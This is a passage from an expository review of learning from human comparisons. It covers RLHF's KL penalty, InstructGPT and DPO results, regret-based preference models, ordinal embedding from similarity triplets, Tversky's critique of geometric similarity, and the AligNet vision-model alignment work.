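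where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model from the first stage, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If training has made a reply 20 times as likely as it was and β is 0.2, the reply loses 0.6 points. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that people actually compared. Far from it, the reward model's scores are guesses, and a policy that maximises them will seek out the guesses that happen to be too high.

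People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference wasn't limited to the annotators who had.

The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired without the screening test that the first had passed, agreed on 77.3%. This disagreement limits how accurately a reward model can predict individual answers. If every pair were equally difficult, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of people pick the more popular reply, so the best possible predictor would match about 84% of answers. If instead some pairs were obvious and people split evenly on the rest, it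 would match only 72.6%. The true ceiling therefore lies between 73% and 84%, provided that the annotators answer independently. OpenAI's reward models matched 72.4% of answers from the annotators whose comparisons they were trained on and 69.6% from other annotators, so they may have had little left to learn from this kind of data.

The instructions also affect which reply contractors prefer. They were told to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same pair of replies could be judged differently. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns the model with a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers.

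### Removing the reward model

PPO is difficult to run because it has to generate text throughout training and keep several large networks in memory. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that uses a short piece of algebra to remove the need for both the reward model and reinforcement learning.

Take a single prompt. The aim of RLHF is to choose probabilities π(*y*) for all possible replies so as to maximise

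Σ π(*y*) [ *r*(*y*) − β ln( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ) ].

At the best choice, the expression in square brackets has the same value for every reply. If it didn't, moving a little probability from a reply with a low value to one with a high value would raise the total. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for the probabilities gives

π*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model produces reply *A* half as often as reply *B*, but *A*'s score is one point higher. With β = 0.5, the best policy produces *A* 3.7 times as often as *B*. With β = 2, the penalty is stricter, and *A* remains the rarer reply, at 0.8 times the frequency of *B*.

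The formula also works backwards. Solved for the score, it becomes

*r*(*y*) = β ln( π*(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ) + β ln *Z*.

Nobody can compute *Z* in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and *Z* is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. Write *h*(*y*) for β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), which measures how much more likely training has made a reply. The chance that people prefer *A* to *B* is then σ(*h*(*A*) − *h*(*B*)), and the loss for one comparison is

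−ln σ( *h*(winner) − *h*(loser) ).

The language model now acts as its own reward model. Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and gives each pair a weight that depends on how wrong the model currently is about it. At the start, π equals π₀, so every pair has a weight of 50%. The weight is 5% for a pair that the model orders correctly by three points and 95% for one it orders wrongly by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

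"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

Human judges agreed more often when the contest was less close, which also fits the hidden-score view. Two judges agreed 65% of the time when comparing DPO with PPO, which were closely matched, and 87% of the time when comparing ordinary PPO with a much more random version that won only 17% of comparisons.

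However, DPO shares the Bradley-Terry model's problem with unanimous results, which is that no finite gap fits them best. Most data sets contain only one judgement per pair, which the loss treats as unanimous, so it keeps driving the loser's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. Raheja and Pochhi describe a successor, identity preference optimization (IPO), that replaces the logarithm with the squared distance between the gap and a target of 1. Under this loss, the best gap is 0.6 for an 80–20 split and 1 for a unanimous result, so a single judgement can't push the model indefinitely. Another successor, KTO, learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of pairs.

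Unlike PPO, which keeps generating new replies and scoring them, DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that a method with fixed data needs examples covering everything a policy might produce, while a method that generates its own data needs coverage only of what the best policy would produce. They use this to explain why PPO has done better than DPO when the comparisons lack variety. The Pong player had a more specific form of this problem. A common remedy, similar to the one used there, is to train with DPO, collect comparisons on the new model's replies, and train again.

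### Reward so far, or distance from the best

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare clips by their partial return, the sum of the rewards collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead compare how well the system acted, given the position it was in.

Suppose a delivery van is six steps from its destination and loses one point per step. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula gives each an even chance of being preferred, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

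Knox and colleagues propose regret instead. Let *V* be the highest total reward that the van could still collect from a given position. When actions have predictable results,

regret = *V*(start) − ( reward in the clip + *V*(end) ).

Regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 for the van that approaches its destination and −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4 for the van that drives away. With these values, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. When chance affects the outcome, regret is calculated with the effect of luck removed, so buying a lottery ticket is equally unwise whether or not the ticket wins.

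Whether people judge by partial return or by regret affects what a learner can find out from their preferences. Suppose that a gamble pays either 11 points or −10, with equal chances, and that the safe option pays nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A perfectly consistent person who judges by partial return ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last in both cases, so a learner can't tell from the answers whether to gamble. Some inconsistency would help, because how often people contradict themselves reveals the size of the gaps between outcomes. A person who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, so the learner can tell the two cases apart even if the person is perfectly consistent.

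A second problem affects tasks that can end early. Adding two points to every step changes the van's reward from −1 to +1. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so under partial return no preference changes, but the best policy is now to drive around forever. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks for another reason, which also avoided this problem.

To test whether partial return or regret better describes people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game with known rewards, presented as dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Guessing gives a person's actual answer a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. Partial return typically gave it 54% (loss 0.62) and regret 57% (loss 0.57). When the difference in partial return was held constant, people still favoured clips that ended in better positions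 than they began. Rewards learned through regret also produced near-optimal driving more often from small samples, although both methods succeeded with enough data.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward in a clip, and it is consistent with annotators favouring progress in Enduro. It is weaker evidence that they judge exactly by regret, because the volunteers had practised only one simple game and the improvement in prediction was modest. Judging by regret also requires people to recognise the best course of action, which they often can't do in an unfamiliar task.

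*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner's score for each action then estimates how far the action falls short of the best available one, rather than its reward, so the best action scores zero and the others score below zero. A system that picks the highest-scoring action at every step will still behave well. A system that treats the scores as ordinary rewards and adds them up over time is more fragile, because a small upward error would let it raise its total by continuing forever instead of finishing.

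Much of the dispute disappears for chatbots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two accounts coincide when both behaviours start from the same place, have predictable results and run to the end. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. In a longer conversation, a reply that asks a clarifying question may achieve nothing by itself and still be the best move, so what the annotator was judging matters again. *SP3O* (2026) reports that most work still assumes partial return. It proposes a compromise in which people judge a clip by where the current policy is likely to lead from there, so they don't need to know the best possible policy.

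### The place of human comparisons now

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply, but the judgements behind it don't have to come from people. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work on AI feedback, in which a language model that has already learned from people compares new replies using a rubric that people wrote for a quality such as harmlessness. A reward model or DPO can learn from these choices in the same way as from human ones. There is still a hidden score, but it summarises the language model's judgements.

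Developers don't need preference comparisons for tasks where a computer can check the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1 model on mathematics and programming by rewarding correct final answers and code that passed its tests. It still used reward models based on preferences for general requests, which can't be checked this way. Its training algorithm, GRPO, works with either kind of reward because it generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

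In January 2026, Raheja and Pochhi still called RLHF the canonical approach for large language models. The newer sources of reward reduce the role of human comparisons but don't eliminate it. Human comparisons still matter most for qualities that can't be checked automatically, and for testing whether an AI judge agrees with the people it replaces.

The DPO summarization experiment shows why that test is necessary. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which summary covered the important points better, it preferred DPO to PPO 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, it preferred DPO 54% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO 58% of the time. The researchers adopted the second wording because its results were closer to the human ones.

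## The view that a similarity judgement is a noisy reading of a hidden distance

On this view, each item has a position in a space, and the distance between two items measures how different they seem. A person who says a ladle is more like a water bottle than like a pug is reporting that the ladle is closer to the water bottle than to the pug in that space. Nobody can observe the positions, so a learner has to infer them from many such reports.

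The reports contain errors. Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser (2020), in *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features*, expect people to contradict themselves mainly when the two candidates, *b* and *c*, lie about equally far from the reference item *a*. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, give a typical formula. Write *D*(*a*, *b*) for the squared distance between *a* and *b*. Then

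P(the person says *b* is closer) = 1 / (1 + e^(*D*(*a*, *b*) − *D*(*a*, *c*))).

With squared distances of 1 and 2.5, the person picks *b* 82% of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with −*D*(*a*, *b*) as the hidden score of *b*. Each reference item has its own scale of scores, but the scales aren't independent, because all the scores are computed from the same set of positions.

Some researchers also treat preferences as distances. In Hüllermeier and Cheng's *Preference-based CBR*, a person judges two solutions to a problem by how far each lies from an ideal solution, which may not exist. The model multiplies the difference between the two distances by a number that represents the person's reliability. Zero means random answers, and a very large value means no errors.

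If the view is right, a learner should average out conflicting answers about nearly equal distances. Frequent conflicts over distances that ought to be clearly different suggest that the learner has the wrong space, perhaps one with too few dimensions.

### Learning how much each feature counts

The learner's job is easier when it already has measurements of the items and only has to learn how much each measurement matters. Cheng and Hüllermeier studied this problem in *Learning Similarity Functions from Qualitative Feedback* (2008) for case-based reasoning, in which a system handles a new case by looking up the most similar past cases. An expert can usually say how to compare two cases in one respect, such as age or temperature, but it is harder to decide how many years of age count as much as one degree.

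They call the distance in a single respect a local distance, δᵢ, and add the local distances up with weights:

Δ(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*ᵢ δᵢ(*a*, *b*).

No weight may be negative, since a bigger difference in one respect shouldn't make two cases more alike overall.

Suppose that a user says *a* is more like *b* than *c*. The weights then have to satisfy Δ(*a*, *b*) < Δ(*a*, *c*), which is the same as

Σ *w*ᵢ *x*ᵢ > 0, where *x*ᵢ = δᵢ(*a*, *c*) − δᵢ(*a*, *b*).

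This turns the problem into ordinary classification. The vector *x* is a positive example, −*x* is a negative one, and the weights that separate the two classes are the weights of the distance. Cheng and Hüllermeier used the perceptron, a simple classifier that adds an example to its weights only when it gets that example wrong. Their one change was to set any weight that becomes negative to zero.

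If the local distances are (1, 3) from *a* to *b* and (4, 2) from *a* to *c*, and the user says that *b* is closer, the training example is the second pair minus the first, (3, −1). With starting weights of (0.2, 0.9), the total distance is 2.9 to *b* and 2.6 to *c*, so the learner wrongly puts *c* closer. A full step changes the weights to (3.2, −0.1), and the negative weight is then set to zero. The distances become 3.2 and 12.8, which puts *b* closer, as the user said.

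The learner also now ignores the second respect, although the answer only required the second weight to be less than three times the first. If a later answer gives the example (−1, 2), the learner gets it wrong and moves to (2.2, 2), which satisfies both answers. Any other pair of weights in which the second is between half and three times the first would also satisfy both.

Contradictory answers cause more trouble. Suppose the weights are at (3.2, 0) and the user answers the original question the other way. The learner moves to (0.2, 1). Training on the first answer again returns it to (3.2, 0), and the weights will alternate between these two settings for as long as the learner keeps training on both answers. Cheng and Hüllermeier say their perceptron is certain to settle only if some set of weights satisfies every answer.

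To reduce these accidents, they trained ten perceptrons with a noise-tolerant version of the algorithm, gave each the answers in a different order, and averaged their weights. The average lies near the middle of the range of weights that fit the answers.

The system also uses the ten perceptrons to choose the next question. It takes the two whose weights are furthest apart, picks a reference case at random, and uses each perceptron to rank all the other cases by distance from the reference. It then goes down both lists to the first position where they differ, asks the user which of the two cases at that position is closer to the reference, and retrains on the answer.

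Cheng and Hüllermeier tested their method on simulated answers. They took five data sets, from 150 iris flowers to 3,924 basketball players, drew random weights, and used them to generate between 10 and 100 answers. They checked whether the learned distance ranked the cases in the right order. Ruling out negative weights and choosing which questions to ask both gave a visible improvement, while averaging helped only slightly. Because every simulated user judged similarity by a weighted distance, the experiment doesn't test whether people compare things that way.

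Matthew Schultz and Thorsten Joachims had studied a similar problem in *Learning a Distance Metric from Relative Comparisons* (2003). Their method, an early example of what is now called metric learning, weights squared differences so that *D*(*a*, *c*) should exceed *D*(*a*, *b*) by a margin of at least 1. It favours small weights and penalises any shortfall. Two contradictory answers to the same question have a combined penalty of 2 for any weights that keep the two distances within 1 of each other. Within that range the answers cancel out, whereas they would keep moving the perceptron's weights back and forth.

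Learners of this kind can use similarity judgements inferred from people's behaviour. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg, 2019) mentions search logs, in which two results that a user clicked count as more alike than a clicked and an unclicked one. Such data is easy to collect, but a user may ignore a result for reasons unrelated to similarity.

A weighted sum can't represent a feature that matters only in combination with another. Cheng and Hüllermeier suggest adding products of local distances, or using a non-linear classifier, whose answers may not fit any single order. In more recent systems, such as AligNet for vision models and some that learn which robot movements look alike, a neural network supplies the features too.

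### Placing items with no given features

Often there are no useful measurements, as with the taste of food in a photograph. The learner then has only the answers and must place the items by ordinal embedding. Mason and Nowak treat ordinal embedding as a special case of metric learning, which makes sense if each item has a single feature that no other item shares.

Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, define the objective as finding the positions that minimise the number of answers "*b* is closer to *a* than *c* is" for which *D*(*a*, *b*) > *D*(*a*, *c*). This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve it efficiently in every case. A small move usually leaves the number unchanged, so an algorithm usually can't use it to tell which way to move a point.

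Practical methods therefore replace the count with something smoother. Soft ordinal embedding uses the penalty

max(0, 1 + √*D*(*a*, *b*) − √*D*(*a*, *c*)),

which falls steadily until *b* is closer than *c* by a full unit.

Other methods choose the positions that make the answers most probable. Stochastic triplet embedding (STE) uses the logistic formula given earlier. The crowd-kernel model uses

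P(*b* is closer) = (*D*(*a*, *c*) + μ) / (*D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*a*, *c*) + 2μ),

where μ is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable. A third model, t-STE, gives each candidate a weight of

(1 + *D*/α)^(−(α+1)/2)

and sets the probability of choosing it to its share of the two weights. The usual choice for α is one less than the number of dimensions. In a plane α is therefore 1, and t-STE becomes the crowd-kernel model with μ = 1.

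The choice of formula matters most for items that are far away. Here are the predictions for two questions about items in a plane, where the two distances in each question differ by one unit.

| Distances from *a* to *b* and *c* | STE: *b* wins | Crowd kernel (μ = 1) and t-STE: *b* wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 95% | 71% |
| 10 and 11 | Over 99.99% | 55% |

The distant pair is easier to judge under STE, because STE compares squared distances, and 121 − 100 is much more than 4 − 1. That seems the wrong way round, since most people would hesitate if asked whether a ladle is more like a pug or a poodle. If the person mistakenly picks *c* in the second row, the cross-entropy loss is 21 under STE and 0.8 under the other two, so one careless answer could shift an STE map considerably.

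Vankadara and colleagues compared ten algorithms in about 500 experiments on 15 data sets. When the answers contained few errors, soft ordinal embedding predicted the answers to new questions most accurately on every data set in the main comparison, and it usually found positions that satisfied nearly all the training answers. The more elaborate methods, including a neural network and some that choose their own questions, did no better. Plain STE did better than t-STE on seven of ten data sets, although t-STE had a reputation for keeping close neighbours together.

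However, the triplets in these experiments came from measured distances between data points, so a space that fitted the correct answers always existed. When the researchers reversed some answers or added random errors to the distances, soft ordinal embedding lost its lead at moderate levels of noise and performed about as well as STE, t-STE and a version of the crowd-kernel method. Human data is probably closer to this noisy case, given how often people disagreed about the THINGS triplets.

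A map gives every point a definite position, even when the answers don't determine it. Lohaus and colleagues therefore build many maps, each from a random subset of the answers, and measure how much the distances vary from map to map. The learner can then decline to predict an answer when the difference between two distances is small compared with this variation. The variation also helps to choose the number of dimensions, because it increases when there are too few or too many. Too few dimensions make some answers incompatible, and the maps resolve these conflicts in different ways, while too many leave the positions of the points poorly constrained. Lohaus and colleagues warn that the method can't reveal a mistake that every map shares, such as a wrong formula for the noise.

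Some tasks, such as classification, don't need a map. In *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning*, Perrot and von Luxburg (2018) sort items into classes directly from triplets. Their program takes two labelled items, predicts the class of a new item from which of the two it is closer to, and combines thousands of these weak predictions in a weighted vote. If no triplet compares the new item with a given pair, the program makes no prediction from that pair. The method works in any metric space, so the items don't have to fit into a few dimensions.

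### How many questions a map needs

In *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) collected judgements of which foods in 100 photographs taste alike. Each photograph can be the reference for 99 × 98 / 2 = 4,851 pairs of the others, so there are 485,100 possible triplet questions. At a cent per answer plus fees and checks, asking every question would have cost far more than the researchers could spend.

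Most of the answers are redundant if the items lie in a space with few dimensions. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, prove that any method needs at least on the order of *d* *n* log *n* answers to place *n* items in *d* dimensions so that every triplet is ordered correctly. This holds even for a method that chooses each question based on all the earlier answers.

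The proof adds one item at a time. Suppose 99 foods already have known positions in a plane and a hundredth must be placed. For each pair of the 99, the line halfway between them separates the points closer to one from the points closer to the other. These lines divide the plane into cells. Ordering the 99 foods by distance gives the same result from every point in a cell, so placing the hundredth food correctly means finding its cell.

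There are about 10¹⁵⁶ ways to order 99 foods, but the lines make only about 12 million cells. Each answer carries at most one bit, and log₂ of 12 million is 23.5, so placing the newcomer takes at least 24 answers in the worst case. Summing this calculation over all the foods gives about 1,760 answers, less than 0.4% of the possible questions. In general, the number of cells grows like *k*^(2*d*) for *k* placed items, so each new item requires about 2*d* log₂ *k* bits, and the total for *n* items is of order *d* *n* log *n*.

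The proof assumes the learner is given the exact position of each food once it has found the cell, so real learners may need more questions than the bound. Jamieson and Nowak conjecture that a learner that skips every question whose answer it can already deduce needs only a constant multiple of the bound, and their simulations support this.

Random questions do much worse by the same standard. To locate a cell in a plane, a learner needs the answers for at least two particular lines, and a random half of the questions includes both only a quarter of the time. Jamieson and Nowak conclude that a learner who asks random questions needs to ask nearly all of them, and the number of questions grows with *n*³.

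That result applies to a learner that must get every triplet right, including the near ties. Jain and colleagues require only that the map predict new answers almost as well as the true distances would. They show that about *d* *n* log *n* random answers are enough for this, even if some are wrong. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many. The constants in their bound are too large for a designer to use it to decide how many answers to buy, but in simulations by Vankadara and colleagues, twice *d* *n* log *n* random triplets were enough for a good map. For 100 foods in a plane, that is about 1,800 triplets (with natural logarithms). With less than a quarter of that number, the maps were usually no better than random positions.

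Wilber and colleagues saved money by collecting many triplets from each screen. They showed people one food beside a grid of 16 and asked them to pick the four that taste most similar to it, which yields 4 × 12 = 48 triplets. For $5.10, they got 19,199 distinct triplets and a map that grouped the desserts, meats and salads. The same money would have bought 408 single questions. Each grid triplet was less informative than a random one, partly because some foods came up far more often than others, but there were so many that the map was still much better than one made from single answers. Those single answers were simulated from a map made with the grid answers.

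### Tversky's objection

All these methods assume that similarity behaves like distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that it doesn't.

A distance must be symmetric, meaning that *a* is as far from *b* as *b* is from *a*. Tversky asked 69 people which order they preferred when comparing pairs of countries. Sixty-six preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". In all 21 pairs, most people made the less prominent country the subject of the sentence. Other people rated such pairs as more similar, on average, when the countries were in that order.

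Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so going from *a* to *c* by way of *b* can't be shorter than going directly. In Tversky's counterexample, Jamaica is like Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was like the Soviet Union because both were communist, but Jamaica was hardly like the Soviet Union.

A third experiment tested whether "more similar" and "more different" are opposites, as they should be if both are readings of the same distance. Of the people asked which pair was more similar, 67% chose East and West Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Of those asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanies. Designers who use the odd-one-out task treat picking the item that fits least as the same judgement as picking the most similar pair, and this result suggests it might not be.

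The last experiment concerned context. People chose the country most similar to Austria from a list of three.

| Other country on the list | Sweden | Hungary | The other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

More people chose Sweden than Hungary as the country most similar to Austria when the list also included Poland, but far more chose Hungary than Sweden when Norway replaced Poland. Tversky proposed that people group the countries on the list and give more weight to the features that separate the groups. On his account, people give more weight to communism when Poland is listed, which puts Austria with Sweden, and to geography when Norway is listed, which puts Austria with Hungary.

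Tversky proposed that people compare sets of features instead of positions. If *A* and *B* are the features of *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ *f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α *f*(*A* − *B*) − β *f*(*B* − *A*).

*A* ∩ *B* contains the features they share, *A* − *B* those that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights. People concentrate on the subject of the comparison, so α is normally larger than β.

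Suppose that North Korea and China share features worth 6, North Korea has distinctive features worth 2, and China, about which people know more, has distinctive features worth 12. With θ = 1, α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 6 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 6 − 4.8 − 0.2 = 1. The formula can also explain the judgements about the two Germanies, which had many known features of both kinds, because shared features have more influence when people judge similarity and distinctive ones have more when they judge difference.

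### Geometric replies

Defenders of geometric models replied that distance may be only one part of the judgement. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed adding a term for each item that depends on how many other items lie close to it, with different weights for the item being compared and the item it is compared to. In 1991 Robert Nosofsky argued that many asymmetries reflect a bias towards particular items, such as well-known ones, combined with a symmetric similarity.

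For triplets, the asymmetry may not matter at all. Suppose that the worth of a set of features is the sum of the worth of its members. Tversky's formula for the similarity of *b* to *a* then becomes

*s*(*b*, *a*) = (θ + α + β) *f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α *f*(*B*) − β *f*(*A*).

When someone decides whether *b* or *c* is more like *a*, the last term, β *f*(*A*), is the same for both candidates. Replacing it with α *f*(*A*) therefore doesn't change any answers, and makes the formula symmetric. A learner that sees only triplets can't distinguish a person who follows Tversky's asymmetric formula from one who follows the symmetric version.

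The triangle inequality is just as hard to test with triplets. Adding the same amount to every distance changes no answer, and a large enough amount makes any set of distances satisfy the inequality. However, such a large addition also makes the distances nearly equal, and *n* points that are all equally far apart need *n* − 1 dimensions. Jain and colleagues show that requiring a space with few dimensions determines the amount.

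Triplets can therefore test whether a few dimensions are enough. In a plane, one item can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others (ignoring ties). In 1986 Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson checked limits of this kind in 100 data sets. Most of the perceptual data sets, such as those on colours and sounds, stayed within these limits, but many of the conceptual ones didn't. The largest violations occurred in data sets with a general term, such as "fruit" in a list of fruits, which is close to almost every other item. So ordinal embedding is better supported for judgements of how things look or sound than for judgements of what they mean.

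The context effect is harder to dismiss, since a triplet also shows each pair beside a third item. One reply is that the space stays the same, but people stretch or shrink its dimensions to suit the items they see. In Cheng and Hüllermeier's terms, the weights would change from question to question. This explanation could fit almost any result unless someone can predict the weights in advance.

A simpler explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden, as the blue bus did from the red one. If Norway took votes only from Sweden and all of Poland's went to Hungary, Hungary would have 51%, so only nine points of its 60% would need another explanation. Vote-splitting explains less of Tversky's result with drawings of faces, where the corresponding face rose from 42% to 80% and the same reasoning accounts for a rise to 56% at most. But in *Revisiting Tversky's Diagnosticity Principle* (2014),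 Ellen Evers and Daniël Lakens repeated the studies and found an average effect of under five percentage points, with no sign of it once they had prevented vote-splitting. So the evidence that context changes similarity itself is weaker than Tversky's original percentages suggest.

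## Similarity judgements in vision models and robots

A household robot that carries a mug of coffee across a table has to learn which features of the task matter to its owner and what she wants on a given day. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *SIRL* that she may want the mug far from her laptop on most days, in case it spills, but close to the laptop when it holds only an espresso and she needs the rest of the table clear. Her preference changes from day to day, but it depends on the same features, such as the mug's distance to the laptop and its height above the table.

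Preference comparisons mix information about which features matter with information about what a person wants. If she doesn't care today how close a robot arm comes to her laptop, her answers carry no information about that distance, and the model won't be trained to measure it. The model may also learn a feature that happened to accompany the movements she preferred, such as the side of the table the arm passed over. Similarity questions reveal the features more directly. Two movements should seem alike to her if they match in everything that matters, even when the arm takes quite different paths, and she doesn't have to say which is better.

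People can judge how similar pictures are even when no picture is better or worse than another, which is often the case. For example, they can tell a vision model that a cat belongs with a fox rather than with a starfish.

### What the THINGS judgements contain

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest collection of such answers, the THINGS set of odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people. Because the third object shown with a pair varied, the researchers could estimate how alike the two objects seem across many contexts instead of in one.

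Their model gives every object a score on a list of properties, such as "colourful" or "animal-related". The similarity *S* of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores, so it is high when both score highly on the same properties. The model then predicts

P(*i* and *j* are the most similar pair) = e^*S*(*i*, *j*) / ( e^*S*(*i*, *j*) + e^*S*(*i*, *k*) + e^*S*(*j*, *k*) ).

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, people should choose the three pairs 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

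The model found 49 properties with 1.46 million answers and 66 with 4.70 million. Some of the 66 were finer versions of the old ones, such as dessert instead of food. With the larger dataset, the model predicted similarities within a category better, but it didn't get better at predicting new choices overall (64.1%, against 64.6% before).

Hebart and colleagues also asked some people the same question twice. They estimated the noise ceiling at about 68% across people and 86% within one person. The second figure is probably too high, since only 16 to 20 other questions separated the repeats and people may have remembered their answers. Even so, a good part of the disagreement over THINGS seems to come from differences between people, which count as noise when a single map of the objects is fitted to everyone's answers.

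### How AligNet turns human choices into training data

Vision models often group pictures by the wrong features. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. People mostly pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat because of its background colour and texture.

Training a vision model directly on the THINGS answers works badly, because the millions of answers cover so few pictures that the model can memorise the pictures and lose much of what it had learned earlier. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) therefore uses the human answers to build a teacher model, which then generates a much larger training set called AligNet.

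The teacher starts as SigLIP-So400m, a model that learned from pictures paired with text. It represents each picture as a vector *x* of 1,152 numbers. The researchers left the model itself alone and learned only a linear adjustment,

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*,

so that the adjusted vectors predict human choices through the formula above. A penalty keeps *W* close to a plain rescaling of the space, which would leave every picture's nearest neighbours in place.

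A single human choice doesn't show how close the decision was. The researchers therefore first fitted VICE, which estimates each object's position and how uncertain that position is, and used it to calculate the probability of a person choosing each of the three pairs in a triplet. The teacher learned to match those probabilities. If they are 50%, 40% and 10%, it should make the first two pairs almost equally similar, whichever pair a particular person chose.

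The adjustment raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. Its accuracy had covered a third of the gap between guessing and the noise ceiling of 66.67%, and after the adjustment it covered 85%.

The next step requires no human judgements. The teacher processed about 1.3 million pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and an algorithm sorted the resulting vectors into clusters. The researchers drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. These probabilities are called soft labels because they preserve the teacher's uncertainty, not just its most probable answer.

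Other vision models, called students, then trained on the triplets by distillation, which means learning to copy another model's outputs. A student computes its own three probabilities, and training reduces the gap between them and the teacher's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets match. A second penalty keeps the student's weights near their starting values so that it doesn't lose its old skills.

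### Three levels of abstraction

To test the students on more than THINGS, the researchers collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Its coarse triplets show three objects from different categories, its fine triplets show three from the same category, and its class-boundary triplets show two from one category and one from another. Five people answered each triplet.

| Triplets | Agreement between people | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet |
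|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.92% | 35–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 65.92% | 41–63% | 59–63% |
| Class boundary | 89.21% | 70–94% | 93–94% |

The models improved most on the coarse triplets, as the researchers had predicted. Before training, the vectors for lizards lay near those for some plants and fruits with a similar colour or texture, but afterwards they lay near those for other animals. The models improved less on the fine triplets, and one, DINOv1, didn't improve on them at all. Most did, which is a little surprising because the THINGS questions mostly compare objects of different kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 that handles both text and images, scored 61.3% on the coarse triplets without any such training.

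The students score above the human agreement rate on coarse triplets, but the two figures are calculated differently, so this doesn't mean the students judge similarity better than people do. A model has to match the majority of the five people who answered. To measure human agreement, the researchers held out one person's answer at a time and compared it with the majority of the other four, so every individual's quirks counted against the human figure.

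For example, suppose that 60% of people would choose one picture, 40% would choose another and nobody would choose the third. A model that always picks the more popular picture matches the majority of five people 68% of the time. A random person matches the majority of four others only 53% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. The model scores 15 points higher just because it always gives the more common answer. The teacher had no such advantage on THINGS, where the test compared it with individual choices.

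Response times give a better sign that the students learned something about human judgement. People took a median of 2.0 seconds on class-boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds on coarse ones, and they were slower on triplets where they disagreed more. If people judge similarity from noisy readings of hidden distances, they should be slower and disagree more when those distances are nearly equal. The researchers measured each model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the three pairs. On coarse triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet to about 0.5 after it. The AligNet labels contained no response times, so the students could not have copied this pattern directly.

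### What the students gained elsewhere

A space that groups things sensibly ought to help a model learn from few examples. If a model sees one picture of a lizard under the label "animal", it will generalise better when lizards lie near other animals than when they lie near leaves.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with one labelled picture per class, using four models on ten collections of images. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. The largest gain they mention was for DINOv2 on a collection of pet breeds, where accuracy rose 2.7-fold.

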